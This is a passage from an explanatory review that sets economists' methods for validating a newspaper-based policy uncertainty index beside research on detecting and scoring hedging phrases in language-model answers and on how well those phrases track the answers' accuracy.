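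| Smolensk air disaster, April 2010 | control | -0.5 |
| Dispute over judicial reform, July 2017 | control | -1.6 |
| Brexit referendum, June 2016 | policy | +3.2 |
| Covid-19 lockdown, March 2020 | policy | +1.8 |
| Change of government, December 2023 | policy | +1.7 |
| Law and Justice wins a majority, October 2015 | policy | +0.5 |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | external | +0.3 |
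| Russia invades Ukraine, February 2022 | external | -0.7 |

The index reacted to none of the three control events, but it did react to five of the seven policy episodes in the full list. Control events are a good check that few validations of text indices seem to include, but the choice of events matters a great deal. The Smolensk crash killed Poland's president and the governor of its central bank, which could reasonably be expected to make economic policy less certain. In that case, the flat reading is a miss. The "external" label also favors the index. Landowska and colleagues take the lack of a reaction to Lehman Brothers as a sign that the index measures domestic policy, whereas Baker and colleagues count the American index's spike at the same event as a success. A stricter test would fix the events and the expected result for each before anyone looked at the index.

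In the Polish data, shared trends inflate the correlations between the index and market prices. Any two series that drift upwards will correlate, whatever they measure, and the index, gold and Bitcoin all rose over the period. The index correlates at 0.89 with the price of gold and at 0.83 with the price of Bitcoin, but in monthly percentage changes the correlation with gold is only 0.03. The correlation with Warsaw share prices changes sign, from 0.76 to -0.20. Landowska and colleagues therefore rely on changes when they compare their index with other measures. Measured this way, it correlates at 0.26 with both the American policy uncertainty index and the VIX. They concede that the part of the index it shares with foreign series may be general nervousness around the world and not foreign policy uncertainty in particular.

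### Firms that depend on the government

The best evidence that the American index measures uncertainty about policy, and not just bad times, comes from comparing companies. A recession can raise both the index and the volatility of every company's shares, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that the index measures policy uncertainty. But if it does, the correlation should be stronger for companies that sell to the government.

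Baker and colleagues estimated each firm's exposure as the share of its revenue that comes from government purchases, based on the industries it operates in. The share is 78% for makers of guided missiles and space vehicles, 20% for aircraft makers, and small in most industries. They then analysed 5,460 listed companies from 1996 to 2012. Leaving out a control for the level of government purchases, the model is

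$$\log v_{it} = a_i + b_t + \beta\, g_i \log \text{EPU}_t + e_{it}$$

where $v_{it}$ is the expected volatility of firm $i$'s shares in quarter $t$, inferred from option prices, and $g_i$ is the firm's exposure. The term $a_i$ absorbs everything permanent about a firm, such as being in a risky industry. The term $b_t$ absorbs everything that affects all firms equally in a given quarter, including recessions, market panics and the average effect of the index itself. What remains for $\beta$ to measure is whether the gap between exposed and unexposed firms widens when the index rises.

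The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.215, so when the index is 10% higher, a firm that makes half its sales to the government has about 1.1% more volatility, relative to a firm that makes none.

Baker and colleagues compare the newspaper index with the VIX by putting both in the same regression, first for firms in general and then for differences between firms by exposure.

| What the regression explains | Coefficient on newspaper index | Coefficient on VIX |
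|---|---|---|
| Volatility of firms in general | -0.044 | 0.734 |
| Extra volatility of exposed firms | 0.228 | -0.020 |

The newspaper index adds almost nothing to the VIX in explaining the average firm's volatility, but it does explain the extra volatility of firms that depend on the government, and there the VIX adds nothing. General gloom or a shared upward trend would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Versions of the index for particular topics also match volatility in the expected industries. Volatility at defence firms rises with uncertainty about national security, and at financial firms with uncertainty about financial regulation.

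Exposed firms also invest and hire less when the index rises. The index rose by 135% from 2006 to 2012. For a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the government, the estimates imply that a rise of this size goes with a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, which is normally about 4.2%, and of 4.6 points in annual employment growth. As a placebo test, Baker and colleagues looked at sales, which should in theory fall less in the short run because an unsure company can postpone a new factory but keeps selling what it makes. The effect on sales was not statistically significant. This is only limited support, because the estimate for sales (-0.128) is more than half the size of the one for employment (-0.213) and both are imprecise.

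Comparing companies by their exposure to government spending doesn't settle whether uncertainty causes them to cut back. Budget fights often make future spending both less predictable and lower, and a contractor that expects fewer orders will cut back even if it is certain about them. Baker and colleagues controlled for professional forecasts of government purchases, and separately for actual purchases over the following three years, and the results remained. But a forecast of total purchases can't include what a company has heard about its own contracts.

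The evidence is weaker still for the economy as a whole. Baker and colleagues used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several series from their own and each other's past values. In the American data, an unexpected 90-point rise in the index precedes falls of about 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. They suggest that uncertainty may cause the decline, that bad news may cause uncertainty that makes the decline worse, or that the index may just summarise bad news that the other variables miss. Adding consumer sentiment to the model shrinks the effect on production by a third to a half, depending on the order of the variables, so at least some of the effect probably reflects bad news. Baker and colleagues doubt that bad news explains all of it, because of the results for individual firms.

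Causation matters less for validation, though, than for economic policy. An index can measure uncertainty well without causing anything, and hedges don't have to cause errors to be a useful warning of them.

### Measures built from forecast errors

Some economists measure uncertainty by how badly forecasts go wrong, which is the closest thing in economics to a realized error rate. Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2015), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, start from the idea that an economy is uncertain when it is hard to predict, which isn't the same as when it is volatile. If everyone knows that factory output will fall by 5% next month, the fall is large but nobody is uncertain about it. They define the uncertainty of a series $y_j$, looking $h$ months ahead, as the typical size of the forecast error expected at time $t$:

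$$U_{jt}(h) = \sqrt{E\!\left[\bigl(y_{j,t+h} - E[y_{j,t+h} \mid I_t]\bigr)^2 \,\Big|\, I_t\right]}$$

$I_t$ is the information available at time $t$, so the inner expectation is the best forecast anyone could make from it. Jurado and colleagues approximate that forecast with a statistical model using 279 economic and financial series. A second model estimates how the size of the errors changes over time. They average the results over 132 economic series because uncertainty about one series, such as housing starts, doesn't make the whole economy uncertain.

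A count of unusually large spikes in stock volatility gives 17 episodes since the early 1960s. The same rule gives five for the forecast-error measure, in which only the recessions of 1973–74, 1981–82 and 2007–09 stand out clearly. In October 1987, share prices had their largest one-day percentage fall on record and volatility soared, but the economy was barely harder to predict than before. Jurado and colleagues conclude that much of the movement in popular measures of uncertainty is unrelated to uncertainty.

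Baker and colleagues report that their index correlates with this measure at 0.42. A difference in topic again explains part of the gap, since their index covers policy and this measure covers the whole economy.

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2015), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Indices Based on Nowcast and Forecast Error Distributions*, build an index from forecasters' actual errors. They take predictions of economic growth from a long-running survey of professionals and rank each error against past errors. In the third quarter of 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed, growth fell so far short of the forecast that only 7% of past errors were as bad or worse. If $p$ is that share, the index is $\tfrac{1}{2} + |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, which gives 0.93. A year later, growth beat the forecast by an ordinary amount. The error was at the 69th percentile, so the index was 0.69.

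Rossi and Sekhposyan's comparison appears to be the closest anyone has come to checking a newspaper index against realized errors. They compared four existing measures with their own, using forecasts made a year ahead. Stock volatility had the highest correlation with their measure, at only 0.29. The correlation was lower for an early version of the Baker index, which included some components that didn't come from newspapers.

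But even a perfect measure of uncertainty wouldn't score very high on this test, because uncertain forecasters are sometimes right by luck. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in calm quarters and 2 points in uncertain ones, and half the quarters are calm. An index that identified every quarter correctly would have a correlation of only 0.39 with the size of the errors. The ceiling depends on how much uncertainty varies, but a correlation of 0.29 is clearly better than it looks against a maximum of 1.

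### What economists cannot observe

Jurado and colleagues write that "no objective measure of uncertainty exists", so economists can only check a text index against imperfect stand-ins. The VIX depends partly on investors' appetite for risk, the Beige Book uses the same word as the newspapers, and forecast errors depend on the forecaster's skill. When the index disagrees with a stand-in, as it did with the VIX in early 2025, either could be wrong.

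Researchers who study a language model are in a better position, because they can mark thousands of its answers right or wrong, one by one, whereas Baker and colleagues had 112 quarters for their audit comparison. Unlike economists, who can't rerun a year such as 2008, they can also put the same question to the model again, or to another model, which removes differences in difficulty much as $b_t$ removes recessions.

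An answer key shows whether an answer was wrong, but not how likely it was to be wrong, so scores for hedges have the same kind of ceiling as scores for the newspaper index. Suppose half of a model's answers are on familiar topics, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are on obscure ones, where it is right 60% of the time. If it hedges every answer on the obscure topics and no others, 80% of its wrong answers are hedged, as are 40% of its right ones. That gives an AUROC of 0.70, even though the model has hedged exactly where it should. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to change jobs or what the Federal Reserve will do next year, have no answer key, or none yet.

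## Finding and scoring hedges in model outputs

An answer key shows which of a model's answers are wrong, but researchers still have to identify which ones are hedged. Most studies have too many answers to read by hand, so researchers use programs to find the hedges. Some programs search for words on a list. Others use a second language model to pick out hedging phrases or rate how sure each sentence sounds. All of these programs make mistakes, some of which can make hedges seem to track errors better or worse than they do.

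### Word lists

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used a word list to study how four models explain their verdicts on personal disputes from the internet forum Reddit. Twelve entries count as hedges:

- "seem" and "appear", with any ending
- "might", "could" and "may"
- "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably" and "likely"
- "unclear" and "uncertain"

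Seven others, such as "clearly" and "definitely", count as boosters, which strengthen a claim. The program ignores capital letters and matches whole words, so it doesn't find "may" inside "maybe". It skips a match if "not", "never" or another negation is among the three words before it, because "not clearly" doesn't express confidence. The score is

$$\text{net stance} = \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} \times 100$$

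These rules are sensible and reproducible, but they often fail on sentences like the ones below, which are invented examples typical of factual answers.

| Sentence | Hedges counted | Real hedges | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members may bring one guest. | 1 | 0 | "May" gives permission |
| The war ended in May 1945. | 1 | 0 | "May" is a month |
| She appeared in three films. | 1 | 0 | "Appeared" means "acted" |
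| The minister called the plan "possibly illegal". | 1 | 0 | The doubt is the minister's |
| It is not certain that she lived in Lyon. | 0 | 1 | The list has "certainly" but not "certain" |
| It was not Lyon but probably Dijon. | 0 | 1 | "Not" cancels "probably" |
| I think it was Dijon, but check this. | 0 | 1 | No word is on the list |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their list captures phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" only partially and may not suit other subjects. Explanations of moral verdicts contain few dates or film credits, so the list probably works better there than in the table. In a study of factual errors, though, false matches could distort the results. If questions about dates are harder than average, the month of May will appear more often in wrong answers. The program will count it as a hedge and find a link between hedging and errors that has nothing to do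 with doubt.

The choice of which words to count as hedges can also matter more than the effect under study. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", but read 200 uses and found that none expressed doubt. Two thirds were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable". These words occurred 0.16 to 0.43 times per 100 words. The largest shift in net stance that van Nuenen and Sachdeva report, from retelling a dispute in the third person, was 0.082 per 100 words, or about one marker in 1,200 words, so counting a single badly chosen word could easily have obscured it.

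Results also depend on which text the program scans. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hedging was about a third lower in the explanation than in the reasoning for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, but only 3% lower for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Including the reasoning in the count can make a model look more cautious than it does to users, who may read only the answer.

Biomedical researchers faced these problems long before chatbots because they wanted programs to extract facts from papers without including speculation. In 2010, the organisers of the CoNLL shared task, an annual competition in language processing, asked teams to find hedged sentences in biomedical texts and in Wikipedia. The best systems achieved an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of about 86% on the biomedical texts but only 60% on Wikipedia. The organisers also asked for each hedge's scope, the part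 of the sentence that it weakens, and the best score on this task was 57%. Scope matters for chatbots too. In "The capital is Dodoma, probably because of its central location", the word "probably" weakens only the explanation and expresses no doubt about the capital.

### Extraction by a language model

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used a language model instead of a fixed list to find hedges. They split answers into sentences, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to extract any hedging phrases, and used another prompt to merge phrases that were essentially the same. Their instructions include the example "I think the Warcraft wiki says 13,000 years, but I could be mistaken", where the phrases to extract are "I think" and "I could be mistaken". The twelve-entry list would find only "could"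 in that sentence.

Liu and Cohan labelled 300 samples by hand and found that the extraction had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.0. The newspaper keywords had a lower precision (0.61) and recall (0.69), but deciding whether an article discusses uncertainty about policy takes more judgment than recognising a hedge.

The extraction probably wouldn't do as well on ordinary answers. Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge, to use at most one marker per sentence, and to keep answers to a few sentences. Hedges are rarer when nobody asks for them, and precision falls as they become rarer. If half of the 300 samples contained a hedge, a precision of 0.97 would mean about 5 false alarms among the 150 unhedged samples, or 3%. If only 5% of 1,000 ordinary answers contained a hedge, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 29 false alarms alongside 50 real hedges, and precision would drop to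 0.63.

The perfect recall also depends on what counts as a hedge. The instructions exclude phrases too specific to reuse in other sentences, such as "not available in my current knowledge base" and "most biographical accounts indicate". That made sense for Liu and Cohan, who wanted to study recurring phrases. But a study of errors that used the same instructions would miss these phrases, and the first could be a better warning of an error than "probably".

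The published examples include some doubtful cases. When GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often more hostile" to algae, the extraction recorded "often" as a hedge, though it describes how frequently something happens, not how sure the writer is. Another model wrote that the author of a work was "likely unknown". That "likely" is a real hedge, but the model had not named an author, so there was no answer for the hedge to qualify.

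### Rating how sure a sentence sounds

A judge model rates the whole sentence, so its score can reflect tone as well as particular phrases. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score decisiveness from 0 ("not at all assertive") to 1 ("extremely assertive"). Their instructions include scored examples, in which "The answer is 100" gets 1.0 and "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" gets 0.689.

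To test the judge, Gani and colleagues rewrote short factual answers to include phrases from an online survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, who had asked people what probability each phrase suggests. On 300 of these texts, the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.884 with the human ratings, which means they explained 78% of the variance in those ratings. On 759 longer texts that people had rated for assertiveness, the correlation was only 0.629, and the scores explained 40% of the variance.

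The figure for short texts probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because its instructions already contain scores for several of the survey's phrases, apparently taken from the survey. The figure for longer texts may understate it somewhat, since readers disagree and no judge can match them all. Newer models aren't necessarily better judges. Liu and Cohan tried eight judges on 800 texts from the same source and found correlations from 0.51 to 0.68. The best was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is older than the other Gemini models they tried, and GPT-5 reached only 0.55.

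The number of texts in each prompt can matter too. Gani and colleagues also tested the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the short texts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings when it scored one text at a time and 0.827 when it scored 20 in one prompt, perhaps because it could compare them.

A more basic problem is that the scale mixes how sure the writer sounds with how probable the writer makes the claim seem. In Liu and Cohan's results, sentences with "almost no chance" get an average decisiveness of 0.03. But someone who writes that there is almost no chance that Lyon is the capital of France is very sure that it isn't. Using this scale to predict errors would treat confident denials as extreme doubt. The examples in Gani and colleagues' instructions are also hard to reconcile. The sentence with "probably" gets 0.689, while one saying that certain losses are "likely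 to play key roles" in evolution gets 0.267.

The same instructions also give the maximum score of 1.0 to an answer that avoids the question, such as "not enough information". For the dataset in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) required human raters to score refusals 0. A refusal therefore counts as fully confident in one study and fully unsure in the other, so comparing their results would require removing refusals first.

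### What readers take a hedge to mean

Measuring calibration requires a number for each hedge, but people have long disagreed about what the numbers should be. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent described this in *Words of Estimative Probability* in 1964 and proposed fixed meanings, such as 75% for "probable", give or take about 12 points.

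In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Thomas Wallsten and colleagues measured how much people disagree about what probability phrases mean. Participants saw probabilities as coloured areas on spinners and judged how well each phrase described them. A phrase fitted a range of probabilities, some better than others. The ranges differed a lot between people, but each person's were stable. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, and an average over many readers may not match what any particular reader understands.

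Readers disagree about some phrases more than others. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, as reproduced by Liu and Cohan, the middle half of readers put "probably" between 60% and 75%, "improbable" between 5% and 22%, and "about even" at exactly 50%.

### From phrases to numbers

A mapper is a program that turns a hedged sentence into a number, based on how people have rated similar sentences. Tao and colleagues wanted a mapper that covers more than the 18 phrases in earlier survey data. They had four models write 40,000 answers to factual questions at five levels of confidence. They then picked 10,000 of the answers and collected five ratings from 0 to 100 for each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

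They then discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings. They identified the raters who followed the instruction to score refusals as 0, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of these raters' scores at each intended level of confidence. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the mean, which left 12,762. The final test set contains the 1,622 expressions with at least three remaining ratings.

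Some of this filtering must have removed careless work, since some raters had scored refusals at 100. But it also removed honest disagreement. If a model meant a sentence to convey moderate confidence and most readers thought it sounded very unsure, their ratings could fall outside the permitted range, and the sentence would be dropped from the test set. Even when raters are careful and their scores follow a bell curve, cutting at one standard deviation removes a third of the ratings and roughly halves their measured spread.

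Tao and colleagues trained a small language model on expressions left out of the test set because too few of their ratings passed a filter. Its mean squared error was 51, or a typical error of about 7 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-5's typical error was about 14 points with a simple prompt and 17 with a decisiveness prompt. This comparison is biased toward the small model, which learned from ratings that had passed the same filter as the test data. The small model was much faster, taking about a second to score a set of answers that took GPT-5 over ten minutes.

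Terranova and colleagues preserved the disagreement among raters in their dataset, which has 80 expressions in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. GPT-5 mini wrote four answers to each of 20 questions, one per level of confidence. Between 7 and 10 native speakers per language then gave a lower and an upper bound for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was to be correct.

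For each expression, Terranova and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If reader $i$ gives the range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and $F$ is the share of the curve below a given value, they choose the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_i \log\bigl[F(u_i;\alpha,\beta) - F(l_i;\alpha,\beta)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the share of the curve inside a reader's range. If one reader chooses 20–40% and another chooses 60–80%, the curve has to spread out to avoid missing one range entirely. A curve therefore represents disagreement better than a single number does, but it is less good at representing vagueness that readers share. If all the ranges include 60–65%, a curve confined to those five points fits perfectly, even if every reader gave a range 40 points wide.

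Terranova and colleagues compared three ways to score new sentences. The simplest finds the most similar rated expressions and averages their values. It was off by 0.075 on average, compared with 0.152 for a small trained model and 0.183 for a larger one. They suggest this is because 560 examples are too few for the trained models and hedges don't vary much in wording.

### Differences between languages

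Readers of different languages gave significantly different ratings at every level of confidence. The differences were largest for the least and most confident expressions, where language accounted for somewhat under 40% of the variation in ranked ratings, and smallest for moderate ones, at 14%. Italian and Hindi readers gave higher values than most others to low-confidence expressions, and Japanese readers gave lower values than all others to high-confidence ones. Hindi readers also gave the widest ranges, averaging 29 points, compared with 23 for English readers and 22 for Italian readers.

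If these differences are real, a table of English values would misjudge hedges in other languages. For example, it would give a confident phrase in Japanese too high a number. But the differences may not come only from the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote separate expressions in each language, and its "low confidence" phrases in Italian may be stronger than its English ones. Native speakers did not check the wording in all seven languages before the ratings began. With ten or fewer readers per language, one or two unusual people can also shift the average.

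The attention checks could also have hidden some variation. Terranova and colleagues excluded readers who put the lower bound for a high-certainty expression below 40%, or the upper bound for a low-certainty one above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi readers, two of the Chinese and one of the Japanese, but nobody in the European languages. If some of the excluded readers were careful but understood the phrases differently, the true differences between languages are larger than reported.

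### Models as readers

Judge models do not always interpret hedges as people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English probability words but not others, and that their estimates also diverged from people's in Chinese contexts.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Catarina Belém and colleagues asked people and ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using a phrase such as "likely". Most of the models gave roughly the same answers as people, but the models' answers depended more on whether the speaker's statement was true. This problem matters especially for studies of errors.

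A judge with this bias might score "It's probably Dodoma" at 0.75 and "It's probably Dar es Salaam" at 0.65 because Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania. The scores would then separate right from wrong answers even though the hedge is the same, and a researcher would attribute to the hedge information that came from the judge. One safeguard is to replace the factual content with a blank before scoring, so that the judge receives only "It's probably ___". Extracting only the hedging phrase, as Liu and Cohan do, has much the same effect.

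### An audit for hedges

The audit that Baker and colleagues ran on newspaper articles would work for any of these methods. The sample should be random and include answers in which the program found no hedge. Suppose a program flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and people who read a few hundred of each kind find hedges in 80% of the flagged answers and 4% of the others. The program has then found 800 hedged answers and missed 360, so recall is only 69% even though few of the unflagged answers contain hedges. Baker and colleagues didn't sample articles outside their pool, but hedges are common enough, and answers short enough, to make a full sample practical.

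The readers need a written guide that covers permission, quotations, words like "often" and "roughly", safety warnings, refusals, and hedges on side remarks. They should read the answers in random order without knowing which are right. At least two people should code part of the sample independently, because Sadi and colleagues' raters agreed poorly in their first round.

Researchers can then use the coded sample to choose the hedge words. Twelve candidate words give 4,095 possible lists of at least one word, and a computer can quickly test them all. Researchers should pick the list that agrees best with the readers on one half of the sample and report its accuracy on the other half. They shouldn't pick the list that best predicts wrong answers, because some list will do well by luck, and the later test against errors would partly measure that luck.

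Existing studies have done parts of this.

| Study | Human check | Readers per item | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 200 uses of three rejected words | Not reported | Not reported |
| Liu and Cohan | 300 samples for extraction | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gani and colleagues | 300 short and 759 longer texts, using existing ratings | Several | Averaged |
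| Tao and colleagues | 10,000 expressions | 5 | Mostly filtered out |
| Terranova and colleagues | 560 expressions | 7 to 10 | Kept in the fitted curves |

Many readers rated the sentences in the two mapper datasets, but models had been told to write those sentences at set levels of confidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted hedges that models used without being asked to, but they report no precision or recall for their final list.

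None of the five appears to have tested whether its method makes mistakes at different rates on right and wrong answers. Even a small difference matters. If a program falsely finds hedges in 8% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones, a model that never hedges will get an AUROC of 0.525, about a third of the way from chance to the 0.57 implied by Sadi and colleagues' data.

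## The accuracy attached to each hedging phrase

The most direct test of hedges takes them one phrase at a time. Collect every answer in which a model wrote "probably", check them all, and work out what share were right. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this share marker confidence. For a phrase $W$, a question set $D$ and a model $M$, it is

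$$\text{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{1}{|Q_W|}\sum_{q \in Q_W} \mathbb{1}\bigl[M(q)\text{ is right}\bigr]$$

where $Q_W$ contains the questions in $D$ that the model answered using $W$. The term in the sum is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Can a banana get a virus?", Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times. The marker confidence of "fairly certain" is therefore 20/31, or about 65%.

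Despite its name, marker confidence is the accuracy of a model's answers that use a given hedging phrase, whatever readers think the phrase means. If a model's "perhaps" answers are right 90% of the time, anyone who knows this can treat the word as 90%, even though most people would take it to mean something closer to even odds. But the accuracy has to be consistent across subjects. If "perhaps" goes with 90% accuracy in geography and 40% in medicine, a doctor who relies on the geography figure will trust the model's medical answers too much.

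### Three phrases on two question sets

Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, getting 80% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. It attaches one of three hedging phrases to each answer. The counts are invented.

| Phrase | Easy: right / uses | Easy: accuracy | Hard: right / uses | Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm confident" | 320 / 360 | 89% | 200 / 300 | 67% |
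| "Probably" | 320 / 400 | 80% | 200 / 400 | 50% |
| "Perhaps" | 160 / 240 | 67% | 100 / 300 | 33% |

On both the easy and the hard questions, the model is more accurate when it says "I'm confident" than when it says "probably", and more accurate with "probably" than with "perhaps". But it is correct exactly as often when it says "I'm confident" on a hard question as when it says "perhaps" on an easy one. Using the phrase accuracies from the easy questions to predict those on the hard ones would overestimate every phrase's accuracy by 22 to 33 percentage points, for an ECE of 0.29.

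The AUROC is 0.64 on both sets, so the phrases separate right from wrong answers equally well on each. What fails is the calibration.

### How many uses are enough

Models use some phrases thousands of times and others only a few, and a phrase with few uses has a very uncertain accuracy. Liu and colleagues set a minimum of 10 uses for most of their analyses. If a phrase has $n$ uses and a share $\hat{p}$ of them are right, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for its true accuracy, with $z = 1.96$:

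$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 7 right out of 10, the interval runs from 40% to 89%, which is wide enough to include the accuracies of all three phrases on the easy set above and two of the three on the hard set. For GPT-4o's 20 out of 31, it runs from 47% to 79%.

Liu and colleagues give rough margins of error of 23 points at 10 uses, 10 points at 50 and 5 points at 200. These apply to a phrase that is right about five times in six, and are wider for less accurate phrases.

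Looking at many rare phrases at once makes the problem worse. If twelve phrases each have a true accuracy of 70% and appear ten times each, about two will score 90% or higher by luck alone. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model reserves those two for answers that are more likely to be right.

### Seven models on seven question sets

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five smaller models with publicly available weights. The questions came from seven existing sets:

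- general knowledge and common sense (BoolQ, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA)
- exam questions from many subjects (MMLU)
- medicine (MedMCQA)
- law (CaseHOLD)
- school mathematics (GSM8K)

Liu and colleagues studied only prompted markers. Their prompt told the model to answer first and then add a single epistemic marker. If a model added none, they counted "no marker" as a phrase of its own. Rewording the prompt five ways for two of the models made little difference.

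Liu and colleagues turned the mathematics questions into yes/no questions by proposing an answer to each, which was random in half the cases. One asks whether a man who writes three-page letters writes 223 pages a year. A model can reject that answer without finding the true one, 624, because 223 isn't a multiple of three.

The researchers divided each question set into a training part and a test part. They measured each phrase's accuracy on the training part, used it as the confidence of every test answer containing that phrase, and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE). They also applied accuracies from one set to another, for example from law to medicine. For comparison, they used a separate prompt to ask the models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

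| Model | ECE, phrases, same set | ECE, phrases, other sets | ECE, stated numbers | Rank correlation of phrases across sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 16.0% | 22.7% | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6% | 24.8% | 24.5% | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 23.6% | 21.8% | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.7% | 20.4% | 18.0% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8% | 10.4% | 8.9% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | 17.2% | 12.8% | 0.16 |
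| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 11.8% | 7.6% | 0.28 |
| Average | 8.2% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 0.21 |

Within a question set, phrases had about half the calibration error of stated numbers. The paper reports this for every model, but its table shows that GPT-4o did better with numbers. Across sets, phrases did worse than numbers for every model except Llama.

The within-set result is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison favors the phrases. Liu and colleagues fitted the phrase values to the model's actual accuracy on similar questions but left the stated numbers unadjusted. With this fitting, even a model that wrote "probably" in every answer would have a calibration error close to zero. A fairer test would also adjust the stated numbers using the training questions. Terranova and colleagues provide some support for phrases without such fitting. They took the value of each hedge from human ratings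 and still found hedges better calibrated than stated numbers on multiple-choice questions.

### Why a phrase's accuracy moves

A phrase's accuracy largely reflects how hard the questions are, which helps explain the failure across sets. For each phrase that a model used on all seven sets, Liu and colleagues compared the phrase's accuracy on each set with the model's overall accuracy on that set. The correlation averaged 0.76. When a model did badly on a set, its "probably" answers tended to do badly too, much as in the invented example.

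Some of that correlation is built in, because the answers containing a phrase also count towards the overall accuracy. If a model uses one phrase in 90% of its answers, the accuracy of those answers must be close to its overall accuracy. Each correlation is also calculated from only seven data points.

The spread of the accuracies is stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues measured it with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For phrases with at least 100 uses, the accuracy of the same phrase varied by about 24% of its mean across question sets, while the accuracies of different phrases on the same set varied by only 12%. The question set therefore mattered roughly twice as much as the phrase the model chose.

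The accuracies do bunch together, as Liu and colleagues also complain. They add that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set include a phrase that is right less than 10% of the time. The 10% standard is strange, because three of the seven sets consist of yes/no questions, where random guessing is right half the time. On those sets, a phrase with 10% accuracy would mean that the model had the right answer and gave the other one.

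Difficulty alone can't explain the rank correlations. In the invented example, the hard questions lower the accuracy of every phrase but don't change the phrases' order, so the rank correlation is 1. The average in the study was 0.21, so the order of phrases on one set was a poor predictor of their order on another.

Noise from rare phrases probably doesn't explain the low correlation. Raising the minimum number of uses per phrase from 10 to 100 left the average rank correlation at 0.21. If phrases average 75% accuracy, a spread of 12% is a standard deviation of 9 points, while the sampling error at 100 uses is about 4 points. Noise of that size would reduce a perfect correlation only to around 0.8. Models seem to use the phrases differently on different kinds of questions, perhaps because hedging conventions differ in legal and medical writing.

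Liu and colleagues also compared the ranking of phrases on GSM8K with the ranking on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics questions. The rank correlation was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral, which they take as evidence that a gap in difficulty disrupts the ranking. But both figures are well above the same models' averages across all sets, 0.12 and 0.11, so staying within mathematics seems to have helped even though the difficulty changed.

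### Making a new table for each subject

The obvious remedy is to measure each phrase's accuracy separately for every subject. The within-set error of 8.2% suggests that this works, at least for calibration, but someone has to grade several hundred answers per subject, and more if the rare phrases matter.

It's also unclear how narrow a subject has to be. Liu and colleagues argue that accuracies transfer poorly even within a set if it mixes subjects, citing average errors of 16.0% on MMLU and 14.4% on StrategyQA, compared with 6.3% on medicine and 6.7% on mathematics. But they leave out BoolQ and CommonsenseQA, which both cover a wide range of topics. The error on those two must average only about 2% for the overall average to be 8.2%. StrategyQA also has just 229 test questions, so some of its error is probably noise.

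Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, first tried a table of what people take 115 hedging phrases to mean. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, that table gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. They then fitted new values for the phrases to several models' right and wrong answers, using 300 questions from each of six datasets. The values fitted to GPT-4o raised its AUROC on GSM8K to about 0.6.

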